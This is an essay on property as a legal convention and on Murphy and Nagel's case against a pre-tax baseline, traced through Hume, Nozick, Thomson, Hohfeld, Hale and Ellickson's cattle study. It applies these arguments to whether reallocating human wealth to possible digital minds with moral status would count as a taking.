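# Property as a legal convention and the case against a pre-tax baseline: what it implies for human wealth and digital minds

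## What it would mean to take human wealth for digital minds

Conventionalism about property is the view that people's moral claims to land, money and other external goods depend, wholly or partly, on the property rules in force. A convention in this sense is a rule-governed social practice that could have been different and is binding because people generally follow it. Laws are one kind of convention. The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel applied this view to taxation in their 2002 book *The Myth of Ownership*, concluding that nobody has a moral claim to pre-tax income that is independent of the tax system. Pre-tax income is the amount shown on a payslip or in a set of accounts before tax is deducted, under the laws and taxes actually in force.

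That conclusion bears on a newer question, whether a society would be taking something that belongs to humans if it changed its tax and property rules in favor of minds running on computers. Humans hold the wealth now and would lose some of it, but to say that this wealth belongs to them assumes some account of what makes wealth belong to anybody, and philosophers have disagreed about that for centuries.

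### Digital minds and super-beneficiaries

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and might have moral status. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. On most views a dog, unlike a hammer, has moral status, so kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whatever its owner thinks.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, coined the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They wanted a politer name for the "utility monsters" that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974, creatures that gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people making it lose. Nozick used them to object to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, because it seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Such a creature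 is easier to imagine as software than as a biological being.

The simplest reason to transfer wealth from humans to digital minds is that digital minds could be much cheaper to support. Computer hardware has been getting cheaper for decades, and running a humanlike digital mind could come to cost far less than feeding, housing and transporting a human. A digital mind would also have no use for most of the expensive things people buy, since virtual goods could meet the equivalent needs. Shulman and Bostrom ask us to suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That would be 120 months of digital life for the same energy as one month of human life. These figures are hypothetical, but the argument would still hold if the true ratio were much smaller. If a month of a digital mind's life is worth even roughly as much as a month of a human's,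 then in a shortage the energy would do far more good running digital minds. The argument requires only that digital minds have equal moral status and a lower cost of living, not that they matter more than people.

Whether any digital mind has moral status, or ever will, is disputed. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, describes them as "for now, largely hypothetical" and treats what it takes to have welfare or rights as controversial. Shiller therefore counts systems by outward traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to learn and general intelligence, and thinks there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s. This projection covers systems that will look like candidates for moral status and leaves open how many of them would have interests that matter.

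Nagel himself is among the firmest doubters. In a November 2026 interview, excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Thomas Nagel on the “ridiculous” idea that AI can be “conscious”* (2026), he called it "just ridiculous" to take seriously the question of whether present AI systems are conscious or might soon become so. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), his reason is that brains and silicon chips differ physically, so a machine could reproduce what a brain does without reproducing what it experiences. According to the same summary, the AI company Anthropic has warned investors that its models might be sentient and that treating them well could mean accepting restrictions its competitors do not. In one survey it cites, 33% of the American public thought AI systems would definitely or probably become conscious eventually, and a further 7% thought they already had. In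 another, from 2020, 39% of 1,092 philosophers said that some future AI systems will be conscious.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, take a position nearer to Nagel's. They argue from the architecture of current neural networks that these are unlikely to be conscious, though they do not rule out artificial consciousness. They also argue that even a conscious system of the present kind would lack the unified, lasting point of view that they think personhood requires. Other philosophers deny that consciousness is necessary for moral status, and would give some weight to an unconscious agent with goals of its own. Nagel's doubts about machines do not affect his argument about tax, which is about what humans own. But they do mean that everything said here about digital minds' claims to a share is conditional on such minds existing and having moral status.

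### The objection from ownership

If super-beneficiaries do exist, simple utilitarianism implies that we should transfer everything to them and let humanity perish once it is of no further use to them. Shulman and Bostrom describe this conclusion without endorsing it. Most people want a reason to reject it.

Deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong however much good they do, might rule out taking human wealth for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that these theories often make it supererogatory (admirable but not required) to give all one's own possessions to whoever would benefit most, but impermissible to do the same with other people's. If that is right, it would be wrong for a legislature to give human wealth to digital minds, however much happier it made them.

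The objection protects only what people already own. A digital mind might still have a stronger claim than a human to state aid, such as a basic income, or to natural resources that nobody yet owns. If so, the human share would shrink without anyone's possessions being taken.

In the cases it covers, though, the objection rests entirely on ownership. The generous act and the forbidden act could transfer the same goods to the same recipient with the same good results, and differ only in who owns the goods. So the objection depends on what "the possessions of others" means, and the phrase has two readings.

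On the first reading, it refers to legal entitlement, meaning what a person owns under the law in force. The objection is then weak against legislation, because once a tax is law, a government that collects it takes nothing the taxpayer is legally entitled to keep. Constitutions do limit what a legislature may do to owners, and courts enforce those limits, but within them the point holds. On the second reading, it refers to moral entitlement, meaning what a person has a moral claim to own, whatever the law may be. This gives the objection its full force, because a legislature can wrong people by passing a law that ignores their moral claims. But the objection then also needs the premise that people are morally entitled to the wealth in question, and a land registry or bank statement can't show that.

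Legal and moral entitlement sometimes differ. Under English law before 1870, a married woman's wages belonged to her husband, though hardly anyone now thinks he had the better moral claim. The two could also differ for machines. Lawyers have long treated corporations as "juristic persons", which can hold property although nobody supposes that a corporation suffers, and Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a company-like entity run entirely by an AI agent. Such an agent could come to control assets in law without having any moral status, while a digital mind with moral status might own nothing.

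Legal title may still matter morally. Perhaps people acquire moral claims by living under a set of property rules and relying on them. But someone who thinks so has to argue for it, because using the same word for legal and moral ownership doesn't show that one implies the other.

### When wealth is legitimately held

The standard account of how wealth comes to be morally one's own is Nozick's entitlement theory, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, by Eric Mack, presents the theory as an outgrowth of the view that individuals have moral rights that precede any law or social contract, and that these rights limit what anyone may do to them, even to achieve a very good result. Whether a holding is just then depends on its history, which is judged by three principles. The principle of *acquisition*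 covers how someone comes to own a thing that nobody owned, for instance by making it from unowned natural materials. The principle of *transfer* covers how ownership passes from one person to another, as by gift or voluntary exchange, and the principle of *rectification* covers how to put right an unjust taking. A person is entitled to a holding that came about in these ways, and a distribution is just if every holding in it is just, however unequal the holdings are. In Nozick's example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. Every fan paid willingly out of money that was justly theirs, and Nozick asks how the result could be unjust.

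On this account "legitimately held" has a definite meaning, and Nozick concluded that redistributive taxation violates people's rights. Under his theory, taxing Chamberlain's fortune to benefit digital minds would be as wrong as taxing it to benefit poorer humans. It is unclear how much actual wealth has the just history the theory requires, and Nozick conceded that injustices lie behind existing distributions.

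### Infringing a right and violating it

Even a person with a perfect moral title to something may sometimes have to accept losing it. *Some Ruminations on Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1977 reply to Nozick, distinguishes *infringing* a right from *violating* it. If someone has a right that a certain thing not happen, anyone who brings it about infringes that right, but they violate it only if they act wrongly in doing so.

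In Thomson's example, a child will die without a certain drug. The only supply within reach is yours, locked in a box on your back porch, and you are out of town and cannot be reached. Passers-by break open the box and give the child the drug. They have infringed your rights over the box and the drug but have not violated them, because they have not acted wrongly. Thomson argues that you kept those rights even in the emergency, since the rescuers must at least offer to pay some of the cost afterwards, and it would be hard to see why if you had no right in the matter.

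Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990) adds a court case. A ship was due to leave a dock when a storm blew up. The shipowner kept it there, and the waves drove it against the dock, damaging the dock. The court thought the shipowner had acted prudently but still made him pay for the damage. Thomson's explanation is that the dockowner had a legal claim that the ship leave, even though it was not true that the shipowner ought to have sent it out.

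Thomson argued that Nozick's conclusion about redistributive taxation requires property rights to be infinitely stringent, so that nothing could ever outweigh them, and that they plainly are not. This seems right, but she limited its scope. She thought the rescuers would have to hold back if the box and the drug were of immense value to their owner. All her cases also involve someone who needs a thing to live, and she called taxation meant simply to reduce inequality "a wholly different matter".

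Super-beneficiaries can fall on either side of that line. Thomson's argument supports the claim of a digital mind that already exists and that its operator will delete unless somebody pays for its hardware, because that mind is in something like the child's position. The argument gives little support to a mind that is already secure and would only become happier with more resources, even if it would become far happier. The utilitarian case doesn't distinguish between the two, since it depends only on the size of the gain.

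If a transfer to digital minds infringes human property rights without violating them, the humans may be owed compensation. Full repayment would undo the transfer, but Thomson did not think it was always due, because compensation is meant to spread the burden fairly. The owner of the drug should therefore bear a share like everyone else's. Some debt would still remain. If the humans had no moral entitlement to that part of their wealth, however, there is no infringement and no debt, so whether Murphy and Nagel are right matters even to someone who already agrees that property rights can be overridden.

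### Baselines

All of this assumes we can tell when a person has lost something. That requires a baseline, the starting distribution against which we measure a gain, loss, burden or taking. Suppose a worker has a pre-tax income of 100 and keeps 70 under the present tax, and a new law would let her keep 75.

- Against a baseline of 100, the new law costs her 25.
- Against a baseline of 70, the same law gains her 5.

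Digital minds could make the gap between baselines very wide. Shulman and Bostrom expect them to make possible wealth many orders of magnitude above today's. In a much more modest example, human owners hold 100 now, and the work of digital minds would raise that to 1,000 under present property rules. If a new rule assigns 600 of the 1,000 to the minds themselves, the humans end up with 400, which is 600 less than they would have had under the old rules but 300 more than they have today.

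More arithmetic can't settle which of these descriptions is right. A shortfall from some figure is a taking, in the sense that troubles a deontologist, only if the person had a moral claim to that amount. On Nozick's theory, that amount could be whatever the person would hold after a history of just acquisitions and transfers, with no redistributive tax. But Nozick called each of his principles a "complicated truth" and never wrote one out, so the theory doesn't specify which acts turn an unowned field into someone's property, or what makes a sale valid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he also never addressed how far convention might determine which procedures count in a given society.

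## How conventions and laws create property

Nozick left open how far convention decides what counts as a valid acquisition or sale. David Hume had argued in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that there would be no property without conventions. Jeremy Bentham later credited law with most of what Hume had credited to convention. Immanuel Kant thought that people could claim things without a state, but that only a state could make those claims final. All three denied that anyone could fully own a field among people who recognize no common rules. They disagreed about how much of property exists before there is a state, which matters a good deal to anyone who objects to a tax.

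### Hume's convention without a promise

Hume's explanation of property begins with three kinds of goods that people enjoy: peace of mind, the advantages of their bodies, and their possessions. Nobody can take away peace of mind. An attacker can injure a body but gains no use of what he destroys. Possessions cause conflict because a thief can take them undamaged and enjoy them just as the owner did, and because there are never enough to satisfy everyone.

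Human temperament makes this worse. Hume pointed out that most heads of families spend the greater part of their fortunes on their wives and children, so he didn't think people were simply selfish. But people who favor their own families come into conflict with other families almost as surely as selfish people would. Untrained moral feeling doesn't help, because it is partial too. We think badly of someone who puts a stranger before his own children. So people have to devise a remedy.

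Their remedy is mutual restraint. Each person notices that it is in his interest to leave others in possession of their goods, provided that they do the same for him. Once they have made this plain to each other, they act on it without exchanging promises, like the two men in Hume's example who row a boat together. Hume thought the restraint couldn't have begun with a promise, because promising is itself a convention. It spreads slowly, as people find out how inconvenient it is to break the rule and come to count on one another's conduct. He thought that languages and the use of gold and silver as money developed in the same way.

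The ideas of justice and property appear only once this convention exists. Possession is the physical fact of holding a thing, and property is possession that a society's rules make secure. Hume therefore wrote that anyone who uses the word "property" before explaining where justice comes from is guilty of "a very gross fallacy". He claimed that there was no property to violate before the convention, not that people were free to violate it.

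On this account, property would disappear if either scarcity or partiality did. People don't divide up the air, and close friends don't keep careful track of whose things are whose.

A single act of justice can do harm, as when a good man returns a great fortune to a miser. Hume replied that the benefit comes from the whole scheme, which works only if people follow general rules without asking whether a particular owner deserves his fortune. He added that every individual gains on balance, because without the scheme society would dissolve. Comparing people's lives to life without society sets a low standard, since a landless laborer may be far better off than he would be alone and still have good reason to prefer different rules.

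Hume argued that people adopt property rules out of self-interest, but come to think it wrong to break them because of sympathy. In a large society people easily lose sight of their own interest in good order, yet they dislike even distant injustice because they share the uneasiness of those it harms. Parents and politicians then reinforce this feeling.

### Respecting and raiding as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can express Hume's idea compactly. Suppose you and your neighbor each grow a crop, and each of you can either respect the other's crop or raid it. The numbers below are invented. In each cell, the first is what you get and the second is what your neighbor gets.

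| | Neighbor respects | Neighbor raids |
|---|---|---|
| **You respect** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **You raid** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two neighbors respect each other's crops, each gets 3. If one raids the other, he gets only 2 because he neglects his own field, so neither has a reason to start raiding. If both raid, each gets 1, and neither has a reason to stop first because he would then get 0. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018), a set of course notes, presents Hume's rowers in the same form. Once both men are rowing, neither gains by stopping, so they don't need a state to make them row.

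Your best choice depends on the probability *p* you assign to your neighbor respecting your crop. Respecting his gives you 3*p* on average, while raiding it gives you 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so respecting is better whenever *p* is above one half. This makes sense of Hume's emphasis on repeated experience, since experience raises *p*.

The table understates the gain from theft, which is often large when the victim is not on guard. Suppose a lone raider gets 4 instead of 2. Raiding is then the better choice whatever the neighbor does, so if the two meet only once, both raid. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The convention can survive if they meet repeatedly. Suppose that after each meeting there is a chance *d* of another one, and that each neighbor respects the other's crop until the other raids, after which he always raids. Respecting throughout is worth 3/(1 − *d*) to each. Raiding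 now yields 4 today and 1 at every later meeting, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Respecting is at least as good as long as *d* is one third or more. People who expect to live next door to each other for decades easily meet that condition, but a stranger passing through does not.

Neither version of the game determines who gets what. In the first table's game, local custom might give one family the better land, so that mutual respect yields 3.9 for them and 2.1 for their neighbors. Raiding still yields only 2, so neither family gains by it and this unequal custom is stable too. The reverse custom would be stable for the same reason. If the village moved from one custom to the other, the first family would complain of losing 1.8, but nothing in the game would justify treating their old share as the baseline.

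The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that the need to avoid conflict is a reason to have property rules of some kind, but not necessarily private property. The rules might instead make a pasture common, so that anyone may graze cattle on it, or collective, so that the community decides together how to use it. Waldron notes that some societies have met all their members' needs for millennia without private property in land. His discussion is from an encyclopedia entry reprinted in *An Introduction to the Modern Philosophy of Property*, the Ames Foundation's chapter for law students.

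### Bentham and Kant on property without law

Bentham gave custom a much smaller role. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he called security "entirely the work of the laws", and Mises Wire's *Property Rights and the Will to Own* quotes his best-known line on the subject, "before the laws, there was no property". This view rested on his view of rights in general. Liberty Fund's *Jeremy Bentham on rights as a creation of the state alone* reproduces a passage in which he argued that even an excellent reason for wishing we had a right is not itself a right. He also held that the law cannot give anyone a right without burdening somebody else. If the law makes a field mine, it takes away everyone else's freedom to walk across it.

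Bentham still relied partly on custom. He conceded that "a feeble kind of property" existed before there were laws, in people's expectation of keeping what they had acquired, and he told legislators to work with the expectations they found. His disagreement with Hume is therefore partly about what counts as property. Hume thought a custom that everybody follows was already a rule of property, while Bentham thought it was only a weak expectation until the law secured it.

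In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant held that people can acquire things in a state of nature, where there is no common authority, but that their possession there is only provisional. Someone who fences a field claims to impose a duty on everyone else to keep off it. Kant thought that one person's will cannot bind everyone else's, and that nobody has to respect other people's holdings without some assurance that they will respect his. A state of nature also has no judge to decide where the field ends. A civil condition, with public law and courts, supplies the missing authority, and possession can then become conclusive. Kant held, though, that rights become fully conclusive only when states have joined a universal association that keeps the peace between them.

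Scholars disagree about how much force a provisional right has. Kant sometimes calls such possession "merely" provisional and sometimes treats it as real acquisition. He also writes that a civil constitution secures what belongs to each person without determining what that is. This is close to the view of John Locke, who thought that people could own things before governments existed. Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, argue that provisional ownership is logically impossible. If they are right, Kant cannot use property rights to show that people have a duty to form a state, and would have to derive that duty directly from the right to freedom.

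The three views differ on what a new government does when it draws up its first register of villagers' land. For Bentham, the register turns the villagers' weak expectations into ownership. For Kant, the villagers already have provisional possession, which the government ought to take into account, though it may have to fix the boundaries. For Hume, the villagers may already own their fields, and the government is writing down what they have long agreed on.

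### What an owner has in law

In the early twentieth century American legal writers took up a more technical question, what exactly a person has when the law calls her an owner. Wesley Hohfeld, in a 1913 article that the Ames Foundation also reprints, complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several quite different things. He separated them into four relations, each of which holds between two people and has a counterpart on the other side. For a landowner and her neighbor they look like this:

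| The owner's side | In practice | The neighbor's side |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The neighbor must keep off the land | Duty |
| Privilege | The owner may walk on the land herself | No claim that she keep off |
| Power | The owner can sell the land or give it to him | Liability |
| Immunity | The neighbor cannot sell her land or transfer it to himself | Disability |

"Liability" here means only that someone else can change your legal position, which may be to your advantage.

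An owner can have the legal power to sell her land without the privilege of using it. If she contracts with one person not to sell to a second, she can still make a valid sale to the second, but she would breach her duty to the first. She can also be immune against one person and liable to another. A sheriff with a court order may have the power to sell her land, even though a neighbor does not.

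Hohfeld warned against deducing one legal relation from another. A person may be free to do something without anyone else having a duty to let her, and whether the law should add that duty is a question of justice and policy. The same caution applies to the argument that because a person owns her wages, the legislature may not tax them. This argument infers an immunity against the state from a claim against other private people. She may well have both, but the immunity has to be justified separately.

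Many lawyers later came to think of property as a bundle of such entitlements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bundle theory holds that there is no prior idea of property for the law to reflect, so what a person owns is whatever set of entitlements the law gives her. The property scholars Merrill and Smith call this the conventional wisdom in their field. Hohfeld's analysis doesn't prove the theory, because a believer in natural rights could use the same table to describe moral claims and immunities that no legislature created.

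### Ownership as power over other people

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, the lawyer and economist Robert Hale (1923) argued that when a government protects a property right, it stops non-owners from taking things even peacefully. He was reviewing a book by an economist who thought that the government was only stopping people from using force against owners. The owner can lift the prohibition on peaceful taking whenever he likes, and can charge for doing so. On Hale's description, someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying legal permission to eat them.

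Hale then applied the idea to wages. A worker without property has to eat, but all food has owners, and the law forbids him to eat it without their permission. He may not grow food on other people's land, and he cannot make enough goods to live on without machinery, which also has owners. So he takes a job on an employer's terms, and Hale concluded that the law of property had coerced him into it.

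The coercion is mutual, since workers can threaten to leave and customers can keep their cash. Hale described income in general as the price people receive for not using such powers, and insisted that calling it coercive did not condemn it. Handing a factory over to a union or public officials would transfer the power to constrain people without changing how much of it there was. Hale also observed that customers' control over their cash comes from the law, while workers could withhold their labor even without any law. So even he did not think the law alone determines what people earn.

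In *Property and Sovereignty*, the philosopher Morris Cohen (1927) made a similar argument from Roman law, which distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. Cohen thought that rule over things brings with it a good deal of rule over people. A property right holds between an owner and other people, and its essence is the right to exclude them. If they need the thing to live, the owner can make them do what he wants. Property law also helps decide who gets goods that have not yet been produced. Cohen's example was a ruling that lets a gas company earn 6% on its capital, which gives the company part of what society will produce. Owners of revenue-producing property therefore have, in Cohen's words, "certain powers to tax the future social product". Cohen wasn't attacking private property, since he thought some form of government is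 always necessary, but he thought people should judge it by the standards they apply to other forms of government.

Hale deliberately used the word "coercion" so broadly that it covers the grocer along with the mugger, and he meant no moral judgment by it. A more serious objection than the breadth of the word is that enforcing a claim is different from creating it. A police officer who stops an assault also uses force, but nobody infers that the state created the victim's claim not to be hit. Hale and Cohen show that market incomes depend heavily on which claims the state chooses to enforce, but this leaves open whether the state was morally free to choose differently.

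### Property without a state

In *Of the source of allegiance*, Hume argued that a small society can do without government, but that no society can do without three rules, which secure possession, allow transfer by consent and require people to keep promises. He called these rules "antecedent to government". He thought that people with few possessions have little to steal, and that only growing wealth forces them to set up magistrates. His evidence was a few general remarks about American Indian societies, and later researchers have produced better evidence.

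In *Of Coase and Cattle*, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson (1986) studied how landowners in Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle, to test an example by the economist Ronald Coase in which a rancher's animals trample a farmer's crops. Coase had argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the law's choice to hold the rancher liable or not would make no difference to herds or fences, because the two would bargain to the same efficient result. Shasta County suited the test because its governing board could change the liability rule. Most of the county was "open range", where cattle owners were not liable for accidental trespass on unfenced land. Since 1945 the board had been able to "close" the range in particular areas, making owners strictly liable there, and it had done so dozens of times.

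Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners (11 ranchers, 4 farmers and 13 owners of small "ranchettes"), and 50 were with specialists such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials, with five people counted in both groups. He concentrated on the southern edge of an area that the board had closed in 1973. This boundary ran straight for eight miles across varied country and seemed to have been drawn without regard to local conditions, so any difference between the two sides was more likely to come from the law. He checked what people told him against court files and aerial photographs.

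Every landowner had suffered at least one invasion by someone else's animals. One man had bought seven tons of hay and stacked it on unfenced land, where a neighbor's cattle ate it. Yet the legal rule made no difference to things like the quality of fences. Coase had predicted this, but he thought people would bargain around the law, when in fact they ignored it because learning and enforcing it wasn't worth the trouble for such minor injuries. Neighbors expected an owner to answer for his animals whichever legal rule applied. A victim usually didn't mind losing some grass if the owner fetched the animals within a day or two. People kept a rough mental account of who owed whom, and dealt with persistent offenders themselves. Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, a review of Ellickson's later book, points out that the law did not affect payments between neighbors either, although Coase had expected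 it to.

Ellickson's study shows that people can create and enforce entitlements that owe little to the law, in a place where the state has already settled the larger ones. The economist Bryan Caplan goes further than the evidence when he takes the study to show that informal norms can perform all three functions of law: making rules, settling disputes and enforcing the results. Ellickson warned that his sample of landowners was small and not random, and that it probably overrepresented cooperative people. The norms he found also governed a fairly marginal matter, what to do about straying cattle, rather than who owned the ranches. Courts and a county brand inspector remained in the background, and some residents fought a political battle over closing the range.

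Laboratory experiments can test how people trade when no one enforces property rights. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2008), in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, built a small economy with three goods and three separate villages, whose members had to develop trade networks to import a good available only from abroad. The researchers varied the groups' histories, and subjects who had lived with unenforced property rights found it harder to form the personal arrangements needed for specialization and long-distance trade. This fits the game above, in which two raiders cannot easily stop raiding each other.

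*Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) reports a second experiment, in which subjects could specialize and exchange but could also take each other's goods at no cost. Property sometimes emerged without outside enforcement. This happened where subjects formed groups, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded one another that everyone did better without theft, and showed by their conduct that they meant it. Giving subjects private means of protection, as some versions did, made matters worse on average. Kimbrough and colleagues concluded that Hume was right to call property a convention.

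Both experiments involved small groups, and neither was completely lawless. The experimenter kept the accounts, prevented anyone from getting hurt and paid people what they had earned, all services a state normally provides.

It is less clear what happens among large numbers of strangers, where a cheat can move on. Leeson (2008), in *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, accepts that the threat of a bad reputation stops working in large and diverse populations, but argues that people can make widespread trade self-enforcing by sending signals beforehand that reduce the social distance between them. His evidence comes from trade between groups in precolonial Africa. If he is right, Hume was too quick to assume that large societies need magistrates for trade. Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, argues that a strong property system needs generous help from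 the state against strangers and in transactions, but not necessarily among neighbors or people who share property. Ellickson's ranchers were mostly dealing with neighbors, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

### Shares, patents and bank money

Unlike a cow, which exists whether or not anyone owns it, a share in a company exists only because of law. It is a set of claims on a legal person that company law created. That law also usually prevents the company's creditors from pursuing the shareholders for its debts, even creditors who never agreed to this, such as someone run over by the company's truck.

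Patents fit Hume's account even less well. Two firms can use the same invention at once without getting in each other's way, so intellectual property, as Waldron notes, does not respond directly to scarcity. A patent creates scarcity by allowing one firm to forbid the other to use the idea. One can defend this as a reward for inventors, but not as a way of leaving people in peaceful possession of what they already have.

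Bank money depends on both convention and law. A deposit is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and people accept it in payment largely because they expect others to accept it, much as Hume said of gold. But they also rely on courts to enforce the debt, and often on a government to insure it. Bitcoin shows that a form of money can start without a state, through a convention among people who run the same software, but not that an entire banking system could. Neither the Shasta study nor the laboratory experiments tested whether people without a state could maintain assets like these.

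Property can therefore be made by convention without being made by the state. Every law is a convention in the broad sense, but many conventions, such as those about stray cattle, did not come from a legislature. Someone who argues that nobody has a claim to pre-tax income because the state creates property cannot rely on Hume's theory for that premise, since on his account people had property before they had magistrates. A taxpayer could try to use those older customary holdings as a baseline. That reply has some force for a field or a herd of cattle, but it is much harder to make for a salary that a listed company pays into a bank account.

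## Murphy and Nagel's argument against a pre-tax baseline

In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Murphy and Nagel criticized how politicians, economists and tax lawyers usually judge a tax, which is by how much it takes from people at each level of pre-tax income. This treats pre-tax income as something taxpayers already own and then partly lose. Murphy and Nagel held that nobody ever owns their pre-tax income in this way. "Private property is a legal convention, defined in part by the tax system," they wrote, so it makes no sense to ask what taxes do to property as if the property existed first.

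### The argument step by step

The central argument takes up only a page or two of the book. It has six steps, though Murphy and Nagel don't number them:

1. There is no market without government. *(Factual)*
2. There is no government without taxes. *(Factual)*
3. What kind of market a country has depends on laws and policies that its government must choose. *(Factual)*
4. So people cannot all be entitled to all of their pre-tax income. *(Logical, from 1 to 3)*
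5. People are morally entitled only to what they would have left after tax under a fair system. *(Moral)*
6. So nobody can judge whether a tax is fair by how far it reduces pre-tax income. *(Logical, from 3 and 5)*

The claim about markets is false if taken literally, since people traded long before there were states, and Ellickson's ranchers settled their claims over stray cattle without much help from the law. But Murphy and Nagel were thinking of money, banks, companies, stock exchanges and patents, and nearly all modern income depends on those.

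It then follows by arithmetic that people cannot all be entitled to all of their pre-tax income. If a country's pre-tax incomes add up to 1,000 and the courts, police and regulators that make them possible cost 100, people can keep at most 900 between them. If they tried to keep everything, the courts would close and most of the 1,000 would disappear.

The need to fund government means that people can't all keep their full pre-tax income, but it doesn't rule out using that income as a baseline. Suppose three friends hire a boat for 10 fish and catch 50, 30 and 20. They can't all keep everything they caught, because they owe the boat's owner 10 fish, but their catches are still a sensible baseline. They could argue about whether to split the cost equally or in proportion to their catches, and if the others told the best fisherman to hand over half his catch, he could reasonably object that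 the fish were his. A libertarian can similarly argue that government has to cost something, but the rest belongs to whoever earned it.

Murphy and Nagel need the premise about legal choices to answer this. The friends on the boat all accept that a fish belongs to whoever lands it. A government has to decide the equivalent rules, such as how long a patent lasts, whether an employer may dismiss strikers, and when a company's creditors can pursue its shareholders. Until it has decided them, there are no pre-tax incomes to measure, and different decisions would have given the large incomes to different people.

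Still, a government that chooses the rules may choose wrongly. A believer in natural property rights would say that some rules are right whatever a legislature thinks, and that income earned under them morally belongs to the earner. No fact about markets or governments refutes this. Murphy and Nagel present their moral step as if it followed from the factual ones, but it is a separate premise. Most of the dispute about the book is over whether to accept that premise.

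### Payslips and patents

The pre-tax income shown on a payslip depends partly on whether the legislature taxes the employer or the employee. Suppose a job costs the employer 100 in total, and the government collects 30 of that.

| | Employee pays the tax | They split it | Employer pays the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the employer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payroll tax on the employer | 0 | 20 | 30 |
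| Gross wage | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Tax on the employee | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Take-home pay | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Recorded tax rate | 30% | 12.5% | 0% |

In every column, the employer spends 100, the worker takes home 70 and the government gets 30. Yet across the columns her pre-tax income falls from 100 to 70 and her tax rate from 30% to zero. If she had a moral claim to her pre-tax income, the size of that claim would depend on whether the tax was formally levied on her or on her employer.

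The example assumes that gross wages adjust when the tax changes, keeping the employer's total cost the same. This can take years where contracts or minimum-wage laws hold wages in place. A defender of baselines can also easily fix the problem by using the total cost of the job instead of the gross wage. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, does this when it compares taxes on labor. By that measure the tax is 30% in every column. So the payroll example discredits the gross wage as a baseline but leaves open whether there is a better one.

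Patents are a harder case because the law changes how much profit there is to tax. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 50 a year from a drug while it has a patent, and 5 a year once competitors can copy it. Over 20 years, ignoring interest, the firm makes 1,000 with a 20-year patent, 550 with a 10-year patent, and 100 with no patent.

Now suppose a legislature wants the firm to end up with 550. It can keep the 20-year patent and tax the profit at 45%, or it can cut the patent to 10 years and charge no tax. The firm does equally well either way, but the tax raises 450 for the treasury, while the shorter patent makes drugs cheaper for patients. Yet someone who measures from pre-tax income will say the tax takes 450 from the firm and the shorter patent takes nothing.

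Accounting cannot settle whether the firm's real pre-tax income is 1,000, 550 or 100, because the answer depends on how long a patent ought to last, which is a question about what the law should be. Patents are an unusually clear case because a legislature has to set their length in years. Much the same is true, less visibly, of a landlord's rent, which depends on planning law, and of a surgeon's fees, which depend on how many people the law allows to practice surgery.

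The income taxpayers would have earned with no government is a baseline independent of the tax system. But like life without society in Hume's comparison, it is so low that it gives almost nobody grounds to complain about their taxes.

### Four tests of a fair tax

Most traditional tests of fairness in tax policy measure from pre-tax income. One of them, *vertical equity*, concerns how taxes should differ between people with different incomes. Disputes about it are usually about rates, such as whether a banker should pay a larger percentage than a bus driver. *Taxes, Property, Justice*, a 2005 article by Murphy, describes any answer, flat or progressive, as an answer to "a meaningless question". If the distribution of pre-tax income has no moral significance, a pattern of deductions from it has none either.

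*Horizontal equity* is the requirement that people with equal pre-tax incomes pay equal tax. Suppose a nurse in a public hospital and a plumber each earn 50,000. If the legislature wants the nurse to have 5,000 more to spend, it can cut her tax or raise her pay. The cost to the treasury and the benefit to her are the same either way. Horizontal equity forbids the tax cut, because she would then pay less tax than the plumber on the same income, but it doesn't apply to the raise. It is hard to see why only the tax cut would be unfair.

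People often value horizontal equity as a protection against discrimination. A government that taxed Catholics at a higher rate would wrong them, but it would wrong them just as much by paying Catholic nurses less than other nurses, so the objection to discrimination doesn't need a pre-tax baseline. The legal scholar Ira Lindsay has since argued that even someone who thinks property is conventional can defend horizontal equity.

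The *benefit principle* holds that people should pay tax in proportion to what they gain from government. It allows that the state helped to produce pre-tax income, so it doesn't treat that income as sacred, but it needs a baseline of its own from which to measure the gain. Fried (1999), in *The Puzzling Case for Proportionate Taxation*, had already shown how little the principle settles. The principle treats taxes as a kind of price for public services. In a private market, competition sets the price and customers who think it too high can walk away, whereas a government is a monopoly that can compel people to buy.

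Fried considers the safeguard that nobody should end up worse off. If this means worse off than they would be outside society, nearly any tax passes. Someone who would earn 5 alone on an island and earns 1,000 under the state's protection still gains if the state takes 900, because they keep 100. Almost no program passes if each one must leave every taxpayer better off, since somebody always pays more for a road through Kansas than the road is worth to them. Even a workable position between these two would not settle how to divide the gains from cooperation.

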